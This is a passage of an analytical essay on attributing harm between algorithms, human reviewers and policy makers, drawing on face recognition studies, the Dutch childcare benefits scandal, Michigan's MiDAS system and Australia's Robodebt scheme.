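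People can also give a good algorithm too little weight. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) used the real output of an algorithm that was right on all 160 pairs of faces, and told participants that it had been over 99.9% accurate in earlier tests. Its help made them more accurate, but nobody reached the 100% they would have scored by always following it. In *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) found that people with an algorithm's help did worse than the algorithm alone, because they missed its errors and overruled many of its correct decisions. Like the participants in the LSAT experiment, these people couldn't reliably tell when the AI was wrong.

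### Three innocent men and a score

Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, tested candidate lists that contained only innocent people. They used a reverse image search to find men who looked like a suspect in a surveillance picture from a real investigation. The 149 participants, recruited online, compared the suspect in an armed robbery with three of these men and could pick one of them or "none of them". The researchers randomly assigned each man a "biometric confidence score" of 98, 90 or 84.

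| Score | Average similarity rating (1 to 7) | Participants who picked him |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 38 |
| 90 | 3.58 | 35 |
| 84 | 3.20 | 37 |

The scores changed how similar the faces looked to participants but not whom they picked. Of the 149 participants, 110 (74%) identified an innocent man as the robber. The effect on similarity might partly come from the order of the list, because the man with a score of 98 was always first and the man with 84 was always last.

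A second task tested contextual bias, in which information irrelevant to a comparison changes a person's judgement of it. Participants saw three candidates for another robbery, each with a randomly assigned piece of biography. One had supposedly committed similar crimes, one had served in the Coast Guard, and one had been in prison when the robbery happened. Of the 84 people who picked a candidate, 43 chose the one who had supposedly committed similar crimes.

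Biography therefore influenced the choice in a way that scores did not, but the tasks also differed in the race of the men shown, who were white in the first and Black in the second. Most participants were white, and people find faces of another race harder to compare. Many participants also seem to have been inattentive. Twenty-two picked the man who had been in prison at the time, and only 21 of the 149 correctly judged at least five of six simple statements about what they had seen.

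### The score, the list and the reviewer

Both the list and the reviewer are but-for causes of all 110 false identifications in the scored task. Nobody would have considered these three men without the list, and every participant could have answered "none of them".

The score's effect is harder to determine. If it had no influence on the choice between the men, each would get about 37 of the 110 picks, and the man with a score of 98 got 38. But with so few picks, his true share could be anywhere from about 26% to 43%, so the score may have a moderate effect that the experiment was too small to detect. The scores might also have encouraged people to pick somebody rather than nobody. Stewart and Kukucka could not measure this because every participant saw scores. Including a group that saw the same three faces without scores would have shown how much of the 74% depended on the scores.

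A condition without a candidate list would separate the effect of the search from reviewers' general readiness to see a match. Participants could compare the robber with one man whom police learned of from a tip and who looks no more like the robber than most men his age. Their rate of false identifications would be the baseline. Another group could see a single lookalike, to separate the effect of his resemblance from the effect of having several faces to choose from.

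The number of faces a reviewer sees could matter a great deal. If she wrongly accepts any one lookalike 36% of the time and judges each independently, she will accept at least one from a list of three 74% of the time, even though she is as careful with each face as she would be with a single photograph.

In *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) gave 180 untrained people lists of 50 faces, modelled on the system that Italian police use. Half of the lists included the target. Participants first studied the target's face for five seconds, and could then call it up again beside any candidate. Some saw similarity percentages, some saw them with an instruction to ignore them, and some saw none.

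When the right person was absent, participants picked somebody on 28% of the lists if they saw many faces at once, and on about 40% if they saw one or four at a time. Showing percentages had no significant overall effect. Among people who saw one face at a time, the rate of false picks was 24% without percentages, 44% with them, and 52% when people were told to ignore them. However, each of these groups had only 20 people, and the effect of the percentages did not differ significantly between layouts, so a larger experiment would be needed to establish this pattern.

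Stewart and Kukucka recommend hiding scores, at least until the reviewer has recorded a decision. Mueller and colleagues recommend showing a score, because participants who saw only the word "match" or "mismatch" were more willing to accept a pair as a match than those who saw a score. The two recommendations are compatible, because participants in the Mueller study judged each pair before they saw the algorithm's output. The score in that study also came with a threshold that separated matches from mismatches, which a police candidate list often lacks.

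### Better algorithms leave harder errors

The experiments with random labels used pairs that a good algorithm would not have confused. For *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) instead collected real false positives from four current commercial algorithms. They compared good-quality photographs of about 2,000 people and chose the most similar pairs of different people at three levels of strictness. 801 untrained reviewers judged the pairs without knowing what the algorithm had decided.

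Reviewers wrongly accepted about 9% of the false positives that occur only at loose settings, and 21% of those that still occur at strict settings. The false positives at strict settings are the closest lookalikes, who are also the hardest for people to tell apart.

A stricter setting still lets fewer errors through overall. Suppose an algorithm compares a million pairs of different people. If it wrongly accepts one pair in 1,000, reviewers receive 1,000 false positives and let about 90 through. If it wrongly accepts one in 100,000, they receive ten and let about two through, although each one is more than twice as likely to get past them.

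The human check also added errors. Reviewers failed to accept a third of the pairs that showed the same person. These were the least similar of the matching pairs, so that share would probably be smaller with ordinary photographs.

At the strict setting, the share of false positives that reviewers accepted varied almost twofold between the four algorithms, even though the algorithms were about equally accurate. An agency could therefore reduce how many errors get past its reviewers by choosing a different algorithm, even if the new one made just as many errors.

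Candidate lists appear to have the same problem. According to *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026), Clothier and colleagues found that newer algorithms make a reviewer's task harder. Reviewers given lists from these algorithms were less likely to pick the right person when he was on the list, and less likely to reject everyone when he wasn't.

### From volunteers to police work

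Most of these participants had no training, but many people who run police searches have none either. Stewart and Kukucka cite a US government report that only 5% of FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training, and that untrained staff at seven agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches. Volunteers may be a reasonable substitute for such users, although a detective whose mistake could jail somebody has more reason to be careful than a volunteer paid $2.65.

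The error rates probably overstate how often trained examiners make mistakes. *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage* (Noyes, 2025) compared 61 examiners and 39 professional teams with controls on 20 pairs of faces in which one face wore a mask. Both the examiners and the teams did better than the controls. Edakoth and colleagues expect that examiners would also catch more of the current algorithms' false positives, but they didn't test any examiners.

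Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and Algorithms for Facial Recognition*, found that both experienced and inexperienced reviewers made more false alarms and fewer correct picks with lists of 100 faces than with shorter ones. The list in Robert Williams's case had 243 faces, and the examiner chose the one ranked ninth.

It also doesn't seem to prevent bias. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment in which researchers shuffled the results of fingerprint searches before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top, and more often called it a match. In another experiment, fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements when they heard that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. Face examiners may not respond in exactly the same way, but the fingerprint examiners were professionals doing their usual task.

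Police pictures are also usually worse than passport photographs, which makes them harder for people to compare and affects the search itself. Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2026), in *Accuracy and fairness of facial recognition technology in real-world, low-quality police images*, degraded images of artificial faces and searched for them in a small database with an open-source algorithm. With heavy blur and low resolution, the algorithm missed the right person much more often, while false positives generally became less common. This pattern occurs when the software returns only faces above a fixed score. A system that always returns its top 50 matches will still list 50 faces for a blurred picture, but the right person is less likely to be among them.

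The reliability of a reviewer's pick depends heavily on how often the culprit is on the list. In Naser and colleagues' experiment, people who saw many faces at once without percentages picked the culprit on 62% of the lists that included him and the wrong person on 22% of them. They picked somebody on 31% of the lists that did not include him. If these rates held, 1,000 searches would produce the following results.

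| | Culprit on half of the lists | Culprit on a tenth of the lists |
|---|---|---|
| Right person picked | 310 | 62 |
| Wrong person picked | 265 | 301 |
| Nobody picked | 425 | 637 |
| Share of picks that are right | 54% | 17% |

The rates would probably not stay the same, because reviewers adapt to what they usually see. An Australian passport officer checked about 60 lists a day, and by one estimate only 1 in 400 applications is fraudulent. Route Fifty's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018), an article by one of the researchers in the passport experiment, reports that the average person chose the wrong face 40% of the time. An officer who did that at work would raise about 24 false suspicions a day and see about one real fraud every seven working days. She would presumably soon become more reluctant to pick anyone, and would then miss more real frauds.

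A police force could measure its own reviewers' errors by adding faces of people who cannot have committed the crime. Stewart and Kukucka suggest using lookalikes who died before the crime. If a reviewer picked one, the force would know the choice was wrong without having to solve the case. White and colleagues suggest adding known matches, which would show how often reviewers miss the right person.

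## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The face recognition experiments measured how often people accept a machine's mistake, but not how much the mistake harms the person concerned. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the harm was far out of proportion to anything the parents had done. According to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros. Families lost their homes, and the affair brought down the government in 2021.

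An algorithm picked some of these parents for checking, and officials picked others. To attribute the harm, we need to ask separately why a family came under suspicion and why the consequences were so severe.

### From a small fault to a large debt

Dutch parents who work or study can claim an allowance towards childcare. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), it covers 33.3% of the cost for families with high incomes and up to 96% for those with low incomes. The benefits department of the tax administration pays it in advance and works out the final amount later, so parents have usually spent the money by the time anyone finds a fault in the claim.

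In 2013 the department began to score applications with a risk classification model. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated the model for its report *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020). Staff trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model then compared new applications and changes to existing ones with those examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and childcare, and gave each a risk score between 0 and 1.

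The applications with the highest scores went to a caseworker, who could check the data or ask the parent for documents but could not see why the model had selected the case. The department could withhold payment during the review. If the caseworker approved the application, the department paid the amount it had withheld.

Other families came under suspicion through their childcare agency. In 2013 the tax administration set up a team called CAF (Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators) to find people who organised large-scale benefit fraud. It acted on tips from the police, municipal health inspectors and other tax offices. A tip might concern a childminder whose reported hours were inconsistent, or a single IP address used to log in to several parents' accounts.

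The parliamentary committee report *Unprecedented injustice* (House of Representatives, 2020) describes how these investigations led the department to stop the allowances of whole groups of parents, sometimes without warning, before anyone had examined the individual families. Officials assumed that about 80% of the parents in such a group were in the wrong, but they had no figures to support this. In the CAF 11 case, which affected more than 200 families, the department treated parents this way even though investigators had found no evidence of fraud at the agency.

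A caseworker who found a fault applied the "all or nothing" rule. If a signature was missing, or a parent had not paid all of her own share of the bill, the department reclaimed the allowance for the whole year. Officials could also decide that a parent had acted with intent or gross negligence. She then lost the right to a personal repayment plan and had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments. If she couldn't, the tax administration could seize her car or force the sale of her home. The tax administration rejected about two-thirds of requests for a personal plan on grounds of intent or gross negligence, and in many cases no second official checked the decision.

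No law explicitly required the all-or-nothing rule. In 2009 the department asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could set the allowance at zero when a parent had not paid her own share. He advised that it could set a lower allowance instead and should judge each case on its merits, but he called the strict option "arguable". The department chose the strict option, and the Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld it.

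Court approval then became a reason not to change the rule. In 2012 the responsible minister, Frans Weekers, wanted parents at the agency De Appelbloesem to pay only the contributions they had missed. After the Council of State again allowed full recovery that December, his officials told him he no longer had any other legal option, and he accepted this. The court changed its position in October 2019, and the government introduced proportionate repayment that December.

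### How the model used nationality

One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Not being Dutch raised the risk score, but the department's director said this indicator alone could not produce a high score. The model treated a Dutch citizen with a second nationality as Dutch and did not distinguish between foreign nationalities.

Nationality has some bearing on entitlement, because foreigners can claim the allowance only if they live in the country legally. But the indicator was a poor test of legal residence. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens pointed out that the department could have combined nationality with residence status, so that a foreigner with a valid permit scored the same as a Dutch citizen. Because this less intrusive indicator was available, the authority found the one the department used unlawful and discriminatory.

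The disadvantage the authority identified was a higher chance of a manual check. It didn't have to show how many parents lost money as a result, so we can't tell from its finding how much of the financial harm came from the indicator. On the May 2018 scorecard, the indicator's two values were nine points apart, but we don't know how many applications went to review because of that difference.

The authority could confirm from documents that the department used the indicator from March 2016 to October 2018. The tax administration said it had used the indicator since 2013. It dropped the indicator because it no longer helped predict which applications were incorrect, not because anyone had objected.

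Officials also searched records by nationality without using the model. In January 2014, after a tip about false tax deductions involving 120 to 150 people, they retrieved the records of every Ghanaian national who had recently applied for a benefit, including 6,047 who had applied for childcare allowance. They found no clear link between nationality and abuse. A month later they retrieved the records of 363 Bulgarian applicants and decided to send letters to 246 whom they considered risky. The authority judged these two searches more harshly than the model, calling them "extremely" improper because each singled out one nationality.

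The authority later fined the finance minister €2.75 million over the department's handling of nationality, according to the trade magazine Computable. The government had already accepted the authority's conclusions, as the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021) confirmed in a letter to parliament.

### Who selected the victims

We can't count how many victims were selected by the model and how many were selected by people. The data protection authority examined how the department handled personal data, not what happened to each family. The parliamentary committee's terms of reference left out risk profiles that included nationality.

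The compensation figures don't separate the routes either. By the end of 2025 the government had assessed almost all of the more than 69,000 parents who had registered as possible victims, according to a February 2026 letter published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. The government told the senate that compensation averaged about €40,400 per recognised victim and totalled just over €1.7 billion (Eerste Kamer, 2026). Dividing the total by the average suggests roughly 42,000 recognised victims.

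These payments are a poor measure of the harm. About 60% of recognised victims received the €30,000 minimum, whether they had lost more or less. Some also have claims for further damage. Other harms are difficult to attribute. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes, but we don't know how many they would have removed anyway.

We don't know how many applications the model selected, so we can't put a reliable upper limit on its share of the victims. One employee told the data protection authority that caseworkers received the 100 applications with the highest scores in a month. If that was true in every month from 2013 to 2019, the model selected at most 8,400 applications, enough to account for no more than a fifth of the recognised victims. But the department had told the national ombudsman that it checked, in principle, every application with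 a score above 0.8, as well as some below, which may have been far more than 8,400 applications.

For the families in the CAF investigations, the evidence suggests that people caused the harm. The tax administration said that it never used the model to choose CAF cases, but it did sometimes check whether many parents at an agency already under suspicion had high scores. The model could therefore have strengthened suspicions that people already had, so we can't assume that it contributed nothing to these cases.

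The tax office also admitted giving 11,000 people extra scrutiny because they had dual nationality, according to DutchNews.nl. If the data protection authority is right that the model didn't use second nationalities, the model's nationality indicator can't explain this scrutiny. Requests for data in the CAF investigations, by contrast, covered both of a parent's nationalities.

### What a fairer model or a milder rule would have changed

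An invented example shows how the nationality indicator and the repayment rule each affected the harm. Suppose caseworkers check 100 applications a month and find a small fault in 60 of them. The indicator puts 15 foreign families among the 100 in place of 15 Dutch families. Faults are equally common in both groups, so nine of the 15 families would have one either way.

Each family has a low income and a childcare bill of €10,000. The allowance covers 96% of this, or €9,600, and the parents have not paid the remaining €400. Under the all-or-nothing rule, they must repay the full €9,600. Under a proportionate rule, they would be entitled to 96% of the €9,600 that was actually paid, or €9,216, so they would owe €384.

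| Model | Repayment rule | Total debt of the 60 families | Debt that falls on foreign families because of the indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| With nationality indicator | All or nothing | €576,000 | €86,400 |
| Without nationality indicator | All or nothing | €576,000 | €0 |
| With nationality indicator | Proportionate | €23,040 | €3,456 |
| Without nationality indicator | Proportionate | €23,040 | €0 |

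Removing the indicator would not reduce the total debt, because nine Dutch families would owe what the nine foreign families had owed. However, the indicator is a but-for cause of the whole debt of each of those foreign families. The cost of the discrimination also depends on the repayment rule, because an unfairly selected family owes 25 times as much when the department reclaims everything.

The total stays the same only if the number of checks is fixed. If caseworkers instead checked everyone with a score above 0.8, removing the indicator could reduce the number of checks by lowering some foreign applicants' scores. How much harm an unbiased model would have prevented therefore depends on which of the two descriptions of how the department selected cases is correct.

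A more accurate model might have made things worse. The model looked for incorrect applications, not fraud, so flagging a parent who had forgotten a signature was not a false positive. If random checks found faults in 20 of every 100 applications, and checks selected by the model found faults in 60 of every 100, the model would triple the number of families who had to repay everything. With proportionate repayment, the same accuracy could help parents. The department's director said the aim was to catch errors early so that families would avoid large repayments at the end of the year.

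That aim also gives some reason to doubt that the model led directly to the largest debts. When the model selected a parent's first application, she had not yet received any money to repay. A parent who reported a change to an allowance she already received was at greater risk of having to repay money. According to Amnesty International, caseworkers reviewing the model's selections could label a parent a fraudster and reclaim earlier payments, but we don't know how often they did.

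The milder repayment rule would also have protected many parents from the label of intent or gross negligence. Amnesty reports that the department automatically applied this label to parents it regarded as fraudsters if they had to repay more than €3,000 or had received more than €10,000 in a year. A family that owed €9,600 was over the €3,000 limit, while one that owed €384 was not. The all-or-nothing rule therefore increased both a family's debt and its risk of losing the right to a repayment plan.

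If the department had corrected both faults, the families in the example would owe €384 each, and none would have been selected because of nationality. But these corrections would not have restored the allowances the department had stopped for whole groups of parents. Those families needed someone to examine each case before the allowance was stopped, and to deal quickly with their objections if it was.

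### Amnesty's account and the parliamentary inquiries

Amnesty's report focuses on the model and describes the use of nationality as racial profiling. The data protection authority found discrimination by nationality, but not enough evidence that the department had intended to distinguish people by race or ethnic origin, or could have foreseen that it would do so.

Amnesty International describes the model as "a small but important" aspect of the affair, and lists harsh rules, rigid readings of the law and ruthless debt collection among the other causes. A University of Antwerp summary, by contrast, attributes most of the victims to machine learning and states that the department stopped allowances on the model's prediction alone, without any later assessment by an official. The second claim conflicts with the data protection authority's finding that caseworkers reviewed the applications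 the model selected.

The House of Representatives committee put more emphasis on the people and institutions that made the rules. Parliament had passed the benefits law without a hardship clause to allow exceptions in extreme cases. Officials had adopted the all-or-nothing rule and treated parents as groups, and the courts had upheld full repayment for years. A second parliamentary inquiry reached similar conclusions in 2024, but also criticised several government services for recording nationality as a risk factor.

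The dates support the committee's explanation of why the consequences were so severe. Officials had chosen to require full repayment, and the Council of State had approved it, before the department introduced the model in 2013, so the model can't have been necessary for the policy. The repayment rule also remained in force for about a year after the department removed the nationality indicator.

The committee's report is much weaker evidence about who selected the families. It mentions the model only briefly, but the committee had no mandate to investigate the risk profiles, so we can't infer that they were unimportant. Amnesty's account is more useful for explaining why foreign parents were more likely to be checked.

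Selection and severity were also partly linked. In 2013 the department received €25 million for extra checks on condition that it recovered the cost every year by reducing wrongly awarded benefits. This gave managers a reason to look for more faulty claims and to treat small faults harshly. The all-or-nothing rule was also harder on poor families. In the invented example, a high-income family with the same €400 shortfall would have owed about €3,330, because its allowance was smaller. Amnesty notes that low-income families often belonged to ethnic minorities, so even a model that ignored nationality could have left minorities with the largest debts.

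### Looking for missing controls

Analysts can study such a case without dividing the harm into shares by using system-safety analysis, which engineers have long used in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They map who or what controls each part of a process, what information those controllers receive and how they can correct mistakes, then look for controls that are missing or work badly. Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe (2025) applied this method to the Dutch tax administration in *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* and identified three problems.

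Several divisions could enter and change fraud warnings in the same database, but they followed different procedures. Caseworkers often couldn't tell who had recorded a warning or what anyone had done about it.

The administration also kept a monitoring list of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence. Once someone was on the list, risk models passed any new warning about them to a caseworker. Until 2019, the administration used data from the list to train and test those models. A wrong entry could therefore lead to more checks, which gave officials more chances to find a fault, and the results could then influence later predictions. People stayed on the list for 4.8 years on average.

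The third problem was a misunderstood tick box. If somebody had unknowingly submitted a faulty return, the case was marked "1x1", meaning it needed further assessment. Staff at the debt collection centre had been misinformed about the mark and took it to mean proven fraud, so they refused those people a personal payment plan. This resembles a detective treating an investigative lead as an identification. A clear label, or a phone call to the office that made the mark, could have prevented the harm.

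The analysis is well suited to feedback of this kind. Suppose that a caseworker wrongly puts a mother on the monitoring list, a model later flags her because she is on it, and a second caseworker finds a missing signature. The first caseworker's mistake caused the flag, even though it looks like a model error. If we calculated shares of the harm from separate error rates, we would miss this connection. Enbergs and colleagues can identify where somebody should have broken the loop without deciding how much of the harm to assign to the caseworkers and how much to the model.

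However, the method doesn't show which problem harmed the most families, or how many would have avoided harm if the administration had fixed it. A department with money for only one repair would need that estimate. The results also depend on which processes the analyst examines. Enbergs and colleagues concentrated on those within the tax administration, and none of their three problems is the all-or-nothing rule, so the administration could have corrected all three and still reclaimed a year's allowance over a missing signature.

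A system-safety analysis also needs agreement on which outcomes are unsafe. Segeren, van der Voort and Dobbe (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Algorithms in Social Welfare*, point out that people rarely disagree about this in aviation but often do in welfare. In 2013 Dutch politicians were alarmed by a Bulgarian gang that had claimed benefits using false addresses. An analyst who treated fraud as the main hazard might have considered stopping a whole group's payments a useful safety control. Segeren and colleagues therefore combine system-safety analysis with a study of each organisation's interests and values. This can reveal such disagreements, but it can't determine how much hardship is acceptable to prevent fraud.

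## False fraud findings in Michigan and unlawful debts in Australia

After Michigan's unemployment system had accused tens of thousands of people of fraud, the state re-examined more than 60,000 of the findings. It reported separately on those that a computer had made alone and those that staff had also handled. This gives a better indication of the computer's role than the Dutch records do, since those don't show how many of the wrongly accused parents a model had picked out.

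### How silence became fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The fullest account of it is in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 ruling in a lawsuit by five claimants. The judge called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed "logic trees", fixed rules that the agency had written, and could take a case from start to finish without a person:

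1. MiDAS flagged a mismatch between the wages an employer had reported and the benefits a claimant had received.
2. It sent her a multiple-choice questionnaire. She had 10 days to reply if she had chosen electronic messages and 14 days if she used paper.
3. If she didn't reply in time, it recorded that she had intentionally misled the agency. Certain answers led to the same finding, even if she also indicated that she hadn't meant to give false information.
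4. It demanded the overpaid benefits and a penalty of two to four times that amount.
5. If she neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, it had her tax refund intercepted. If that didn't cover the debt, the agency took money from her wages.

MiDAS could not determine whether a claimant had lied, and claimants could fail to reply for many innocent reasons. Some had moved, and Patti Jo Cahoo had stopped reading the agency's messages because she no longer received benefits. A year after she failed to answer a questionnaire, the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. The agency's questionnaire did not state that failing to reply would lead to a finding of fraud.

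### 93%, 85% and 44%

MiDAS became notorious for the result of a first review in 2016. According to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017), the state re-examined 22,427 fraud findings and decided that 20,965, or 93%, were not fraud.

The completed review was much larger. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives results for 62,784 fraud findings that claimants had not appealed.

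| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

If the 40,195 findings include all of the first 22,427, the agency reversed only about 74% of the rest. The 93% figure therefore overstates how often the computer was wrong when it worked alone, though 85% is still high.

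These shares correspond to positive predictive values of about 15% and 56%. The review doesn't give a false positive rate.

Most of the claimants whose fraud findings the agency reversed had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. The agency could legitimately ask them to repay the overpayment, but not to pay the penalty, which was four times the overpayment and made up 80% of the bill.

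### Whether investigators made the difference

The gap of 41 percentage points may not reflect the effect of human review alone, because the agency did not assign cases to investigators at random and the two groups may have differed from the start. Dane County, by contrast, decided at random which risk scores a judge would see.

Suppose investigators receive 1,000 flags, of which 850 are wrong, and confirm all 150 that are right. If 44% of their findings are wrong, they must have confirmed 118 of the wrong flags and rejected the other 732, or 86% of the computer's errors. But if only 44% of the flags they received were wrong, they could have approved every one without reading it and had the same error rate. The review covered only findings of fraud, so it doesn't show how many flags the investigators rejected.

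The groups probably did differ. In *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency described the staff cases as including contact with the claimant. Claimants who were reached could explain themselves, whereas the computer could make a fraud finding because a claimant had not answered. The computer also went through claims dating back to 2007, according to Government Technology, and people with old claims are more likely to have moved.

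The groups may also be hard to tell apart. The agency's witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings in the case of Kristen Mendyk, another of the five claimants. But the system's log showed "batch", its label for automatic changes, beside steps that took seconds and occurred between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

The review is better evidence of what people can do. Reviewers re-examined 40,195 cases that the computer had processed and reversed 85% of the findings. But they sometimes had new information, were working after a public scandal, and didn't have to follow the logic trees. Staff who made findings between 2013 and 2015 used the computer's logic trees, so an examiner who found no reply on file was supposed to reach the same conclusion as the computer.

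An interim report, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), explains most of the reversals in the staff cases. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 fraud findings in these cases and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%. In 72% of the reversals, it had originally averaged a claimant's wages over a quarter and concluded that she had worked in weeks when she claimed benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice. Excluding those cases, the reversal rate would have been about 20%.

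An investigator who averages wages in the same way as the computer can't catch an error that comes from averaging. The agency's records for Khadija Cole, also one of the five, show wages of exactly $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks. That is an odd pattern for real pay, but someone following the rule had no reason to question it. (Cole later admitted fraud in an agreement with the agency during her bankruptcy, so the pattern doesn't prove that she was innocent.)

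Some of the reversed findings may have been right, because the agency reversed those based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which was often difficult to get. MiDAS, by contrast, had counted a claimant's failure to respond against her.

### A year's income divided by 26

Australia used the same shortcut on a far larger scale, averaging income over a year instead of a quarter. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment approving the latest settlement, describes how Robodebt worked from about July 2015 to November 2019. The Department of Human Services took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over fortnights, and compared the result with what they had reported to the benefits office, Centrelink.

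Suppose a shop assistant earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year. She then loses her job, claims benefits from January to June, and truthfully reports no income. For simplicity, suppose the benefit is $600 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar of income above $200.

| | Actual | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight, July to December | $2,000 | $1,000 |
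| Income per fortnight, January to June | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight, January to June | $600 | $200 |
| Overpayment over 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,200 |

She owes nothing, but on paper she was earning $1,000 a fortnight while on benefits and has a debt of $5,200.

The tax office had the right annual total, she had reported her income correctly, and the software had correctly divided $26,000 by 26. An auditor who tested the software against its specification would find an error rate of zero, however many cases like hers the test included. The fault is in the rule, because entitlement depends on income in each fortnight, which an annual total doesn't show. To find the error, the auditor would have to compare the debts with payslips.

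Averaging can also make a debt too small. If the shop assistant had earned the whole $26,000 while claiming benefits and reported none of it, she would owe $7,800, but averaging would still produce a debt of $5,200. Errors in opposite directions can partly cancel out, so the total for a population might look plausible even if most individual debts were wrong.

### From a mismatch to a debt

Averaging would have done much less damage if the department had used it only to decide which files to check. Instead, the department asked the person to explain the mismatch, and if she didn't provide enough information, it used the averaged figure to calculate a debt. No official had to find out first what she had earned in any particular fortnight. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that averaging as the department used it was neither accurate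 nor lawful.

This removed a human check and left recipients to do the work. In LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, Joel Townsend, the director of Monash Law Clinics, says the system "effectively shifted the onus" of proving whether a debt existed from Centrelink to the people it paid. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's financial regulator, the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so some people needed payslips that were several years old.

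The averaging rule and the missing check interacted, as the false flags and careless checks did in the hypothetical benefits office. Either using actual fortnightly income or requiring an official to obtain payslips first would have prevented the false debts. But here both causes were decisions about how the scheme should work.

### What officials knew

Officials had warnings before the scheme began. According to the Royal Commission's findings, which Beach quotes, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised in late 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation. A minute to ministers in February 2015 reported that the law would have to change. Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, signed the minute on 20 February. By 3 March, officials had drafted a cabinet proposal that said no legislation was needed and did not mention averaging. Cabinet approved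 the scheme as part of a package that the government expected to save $1.7 billion over five years.

The Commission found that Morrison "chose not to inquire" why his department's legal position appeared to have reversed, and that he allowed cabinet to be misled. Morrison has rejected the findings against him. The Commission also concluded that by the beginning of 2017 it had become apparent that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal. The scheme continued for almost three more years, although a tribunal had repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt.

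Officials' knowledge matters mainly for assigning blame, but it also gave them a chance to stop. The decision to continue was an additional cause of every debt raised after early 2017.

### Debts, refunds and settlements

| | Michigan | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful findings or debts | About 44,000 reversed findings | At least A$1.763 billion, against about 433,000 people |
| Money refunded or recovered | More than US$20.8 million in refunds | About A$751 million recovered from about 381,000 people |
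| Class action settlements | US$20 million | A$112 million in 2021 and up to A$548.5 million in 2026 |

The Michigan settlement covers only a small part of the harm. It went to about 3,000 people, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024), while the findings in the state's review concerned 49,910. One reason is that the state's supreme court limited the class to people from whom the agency had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud*, 2022).

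In Australia, about 125,000 registered claimants will share A$475 million of the 2026 settlement, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The rest of the settlement covers legal and administrative costs. Claimants can choose a fixed payment or ask for an individual assessment. The fixed payment is A$1,750 or A$1,000, depending on whether they had repaid money they didn't owe. The fixed payments are expected to end in March 2027 and the individual ones to start in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

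SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That is roughly the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements, so it seems to include about A$1 billion that the government demanded but never received. Financial totals like this don't measure the scheme's harm to people. Some of the people accused of owing money died by suicide, and the new settlement covers bereaved relatives with a psychiatric illness if a false debt materially contributed to the death.

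### Managers and designers as a third cause

Dividing harm only between "model" and "human" can leave all of it unattributed. Suppose that Robodebt produced 1,000 false debts like the shop assistant's. An analyst compares the software with software that carries out its specification perfectly, and finds no excess debts. She then compares the staff with staff who follow their instructions perfectly, and again finds none. She therefore attributes no harm to either, because both reference standards include the rule that caused the false debts.

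She could choose a stricter standard for the software or the staff, but that would attribute the harm to the wrong party. Comparing the software with a system that uses fortnightly income would attribute all 1,000 debts to the "model", and the department might conclude that it needed better programmers. Comparing the staff with people who would have refused to apply the rule would attribute the debts to the "human", even though the clerks had no authority to change the rule. If she instead adds the managers as a third party and compares them with managers who would have chosen a lawful rule, their share is 1,000 and the other two are zero. In a real system, software faults and careless checking would add to the total, and all three shares could be above zero.

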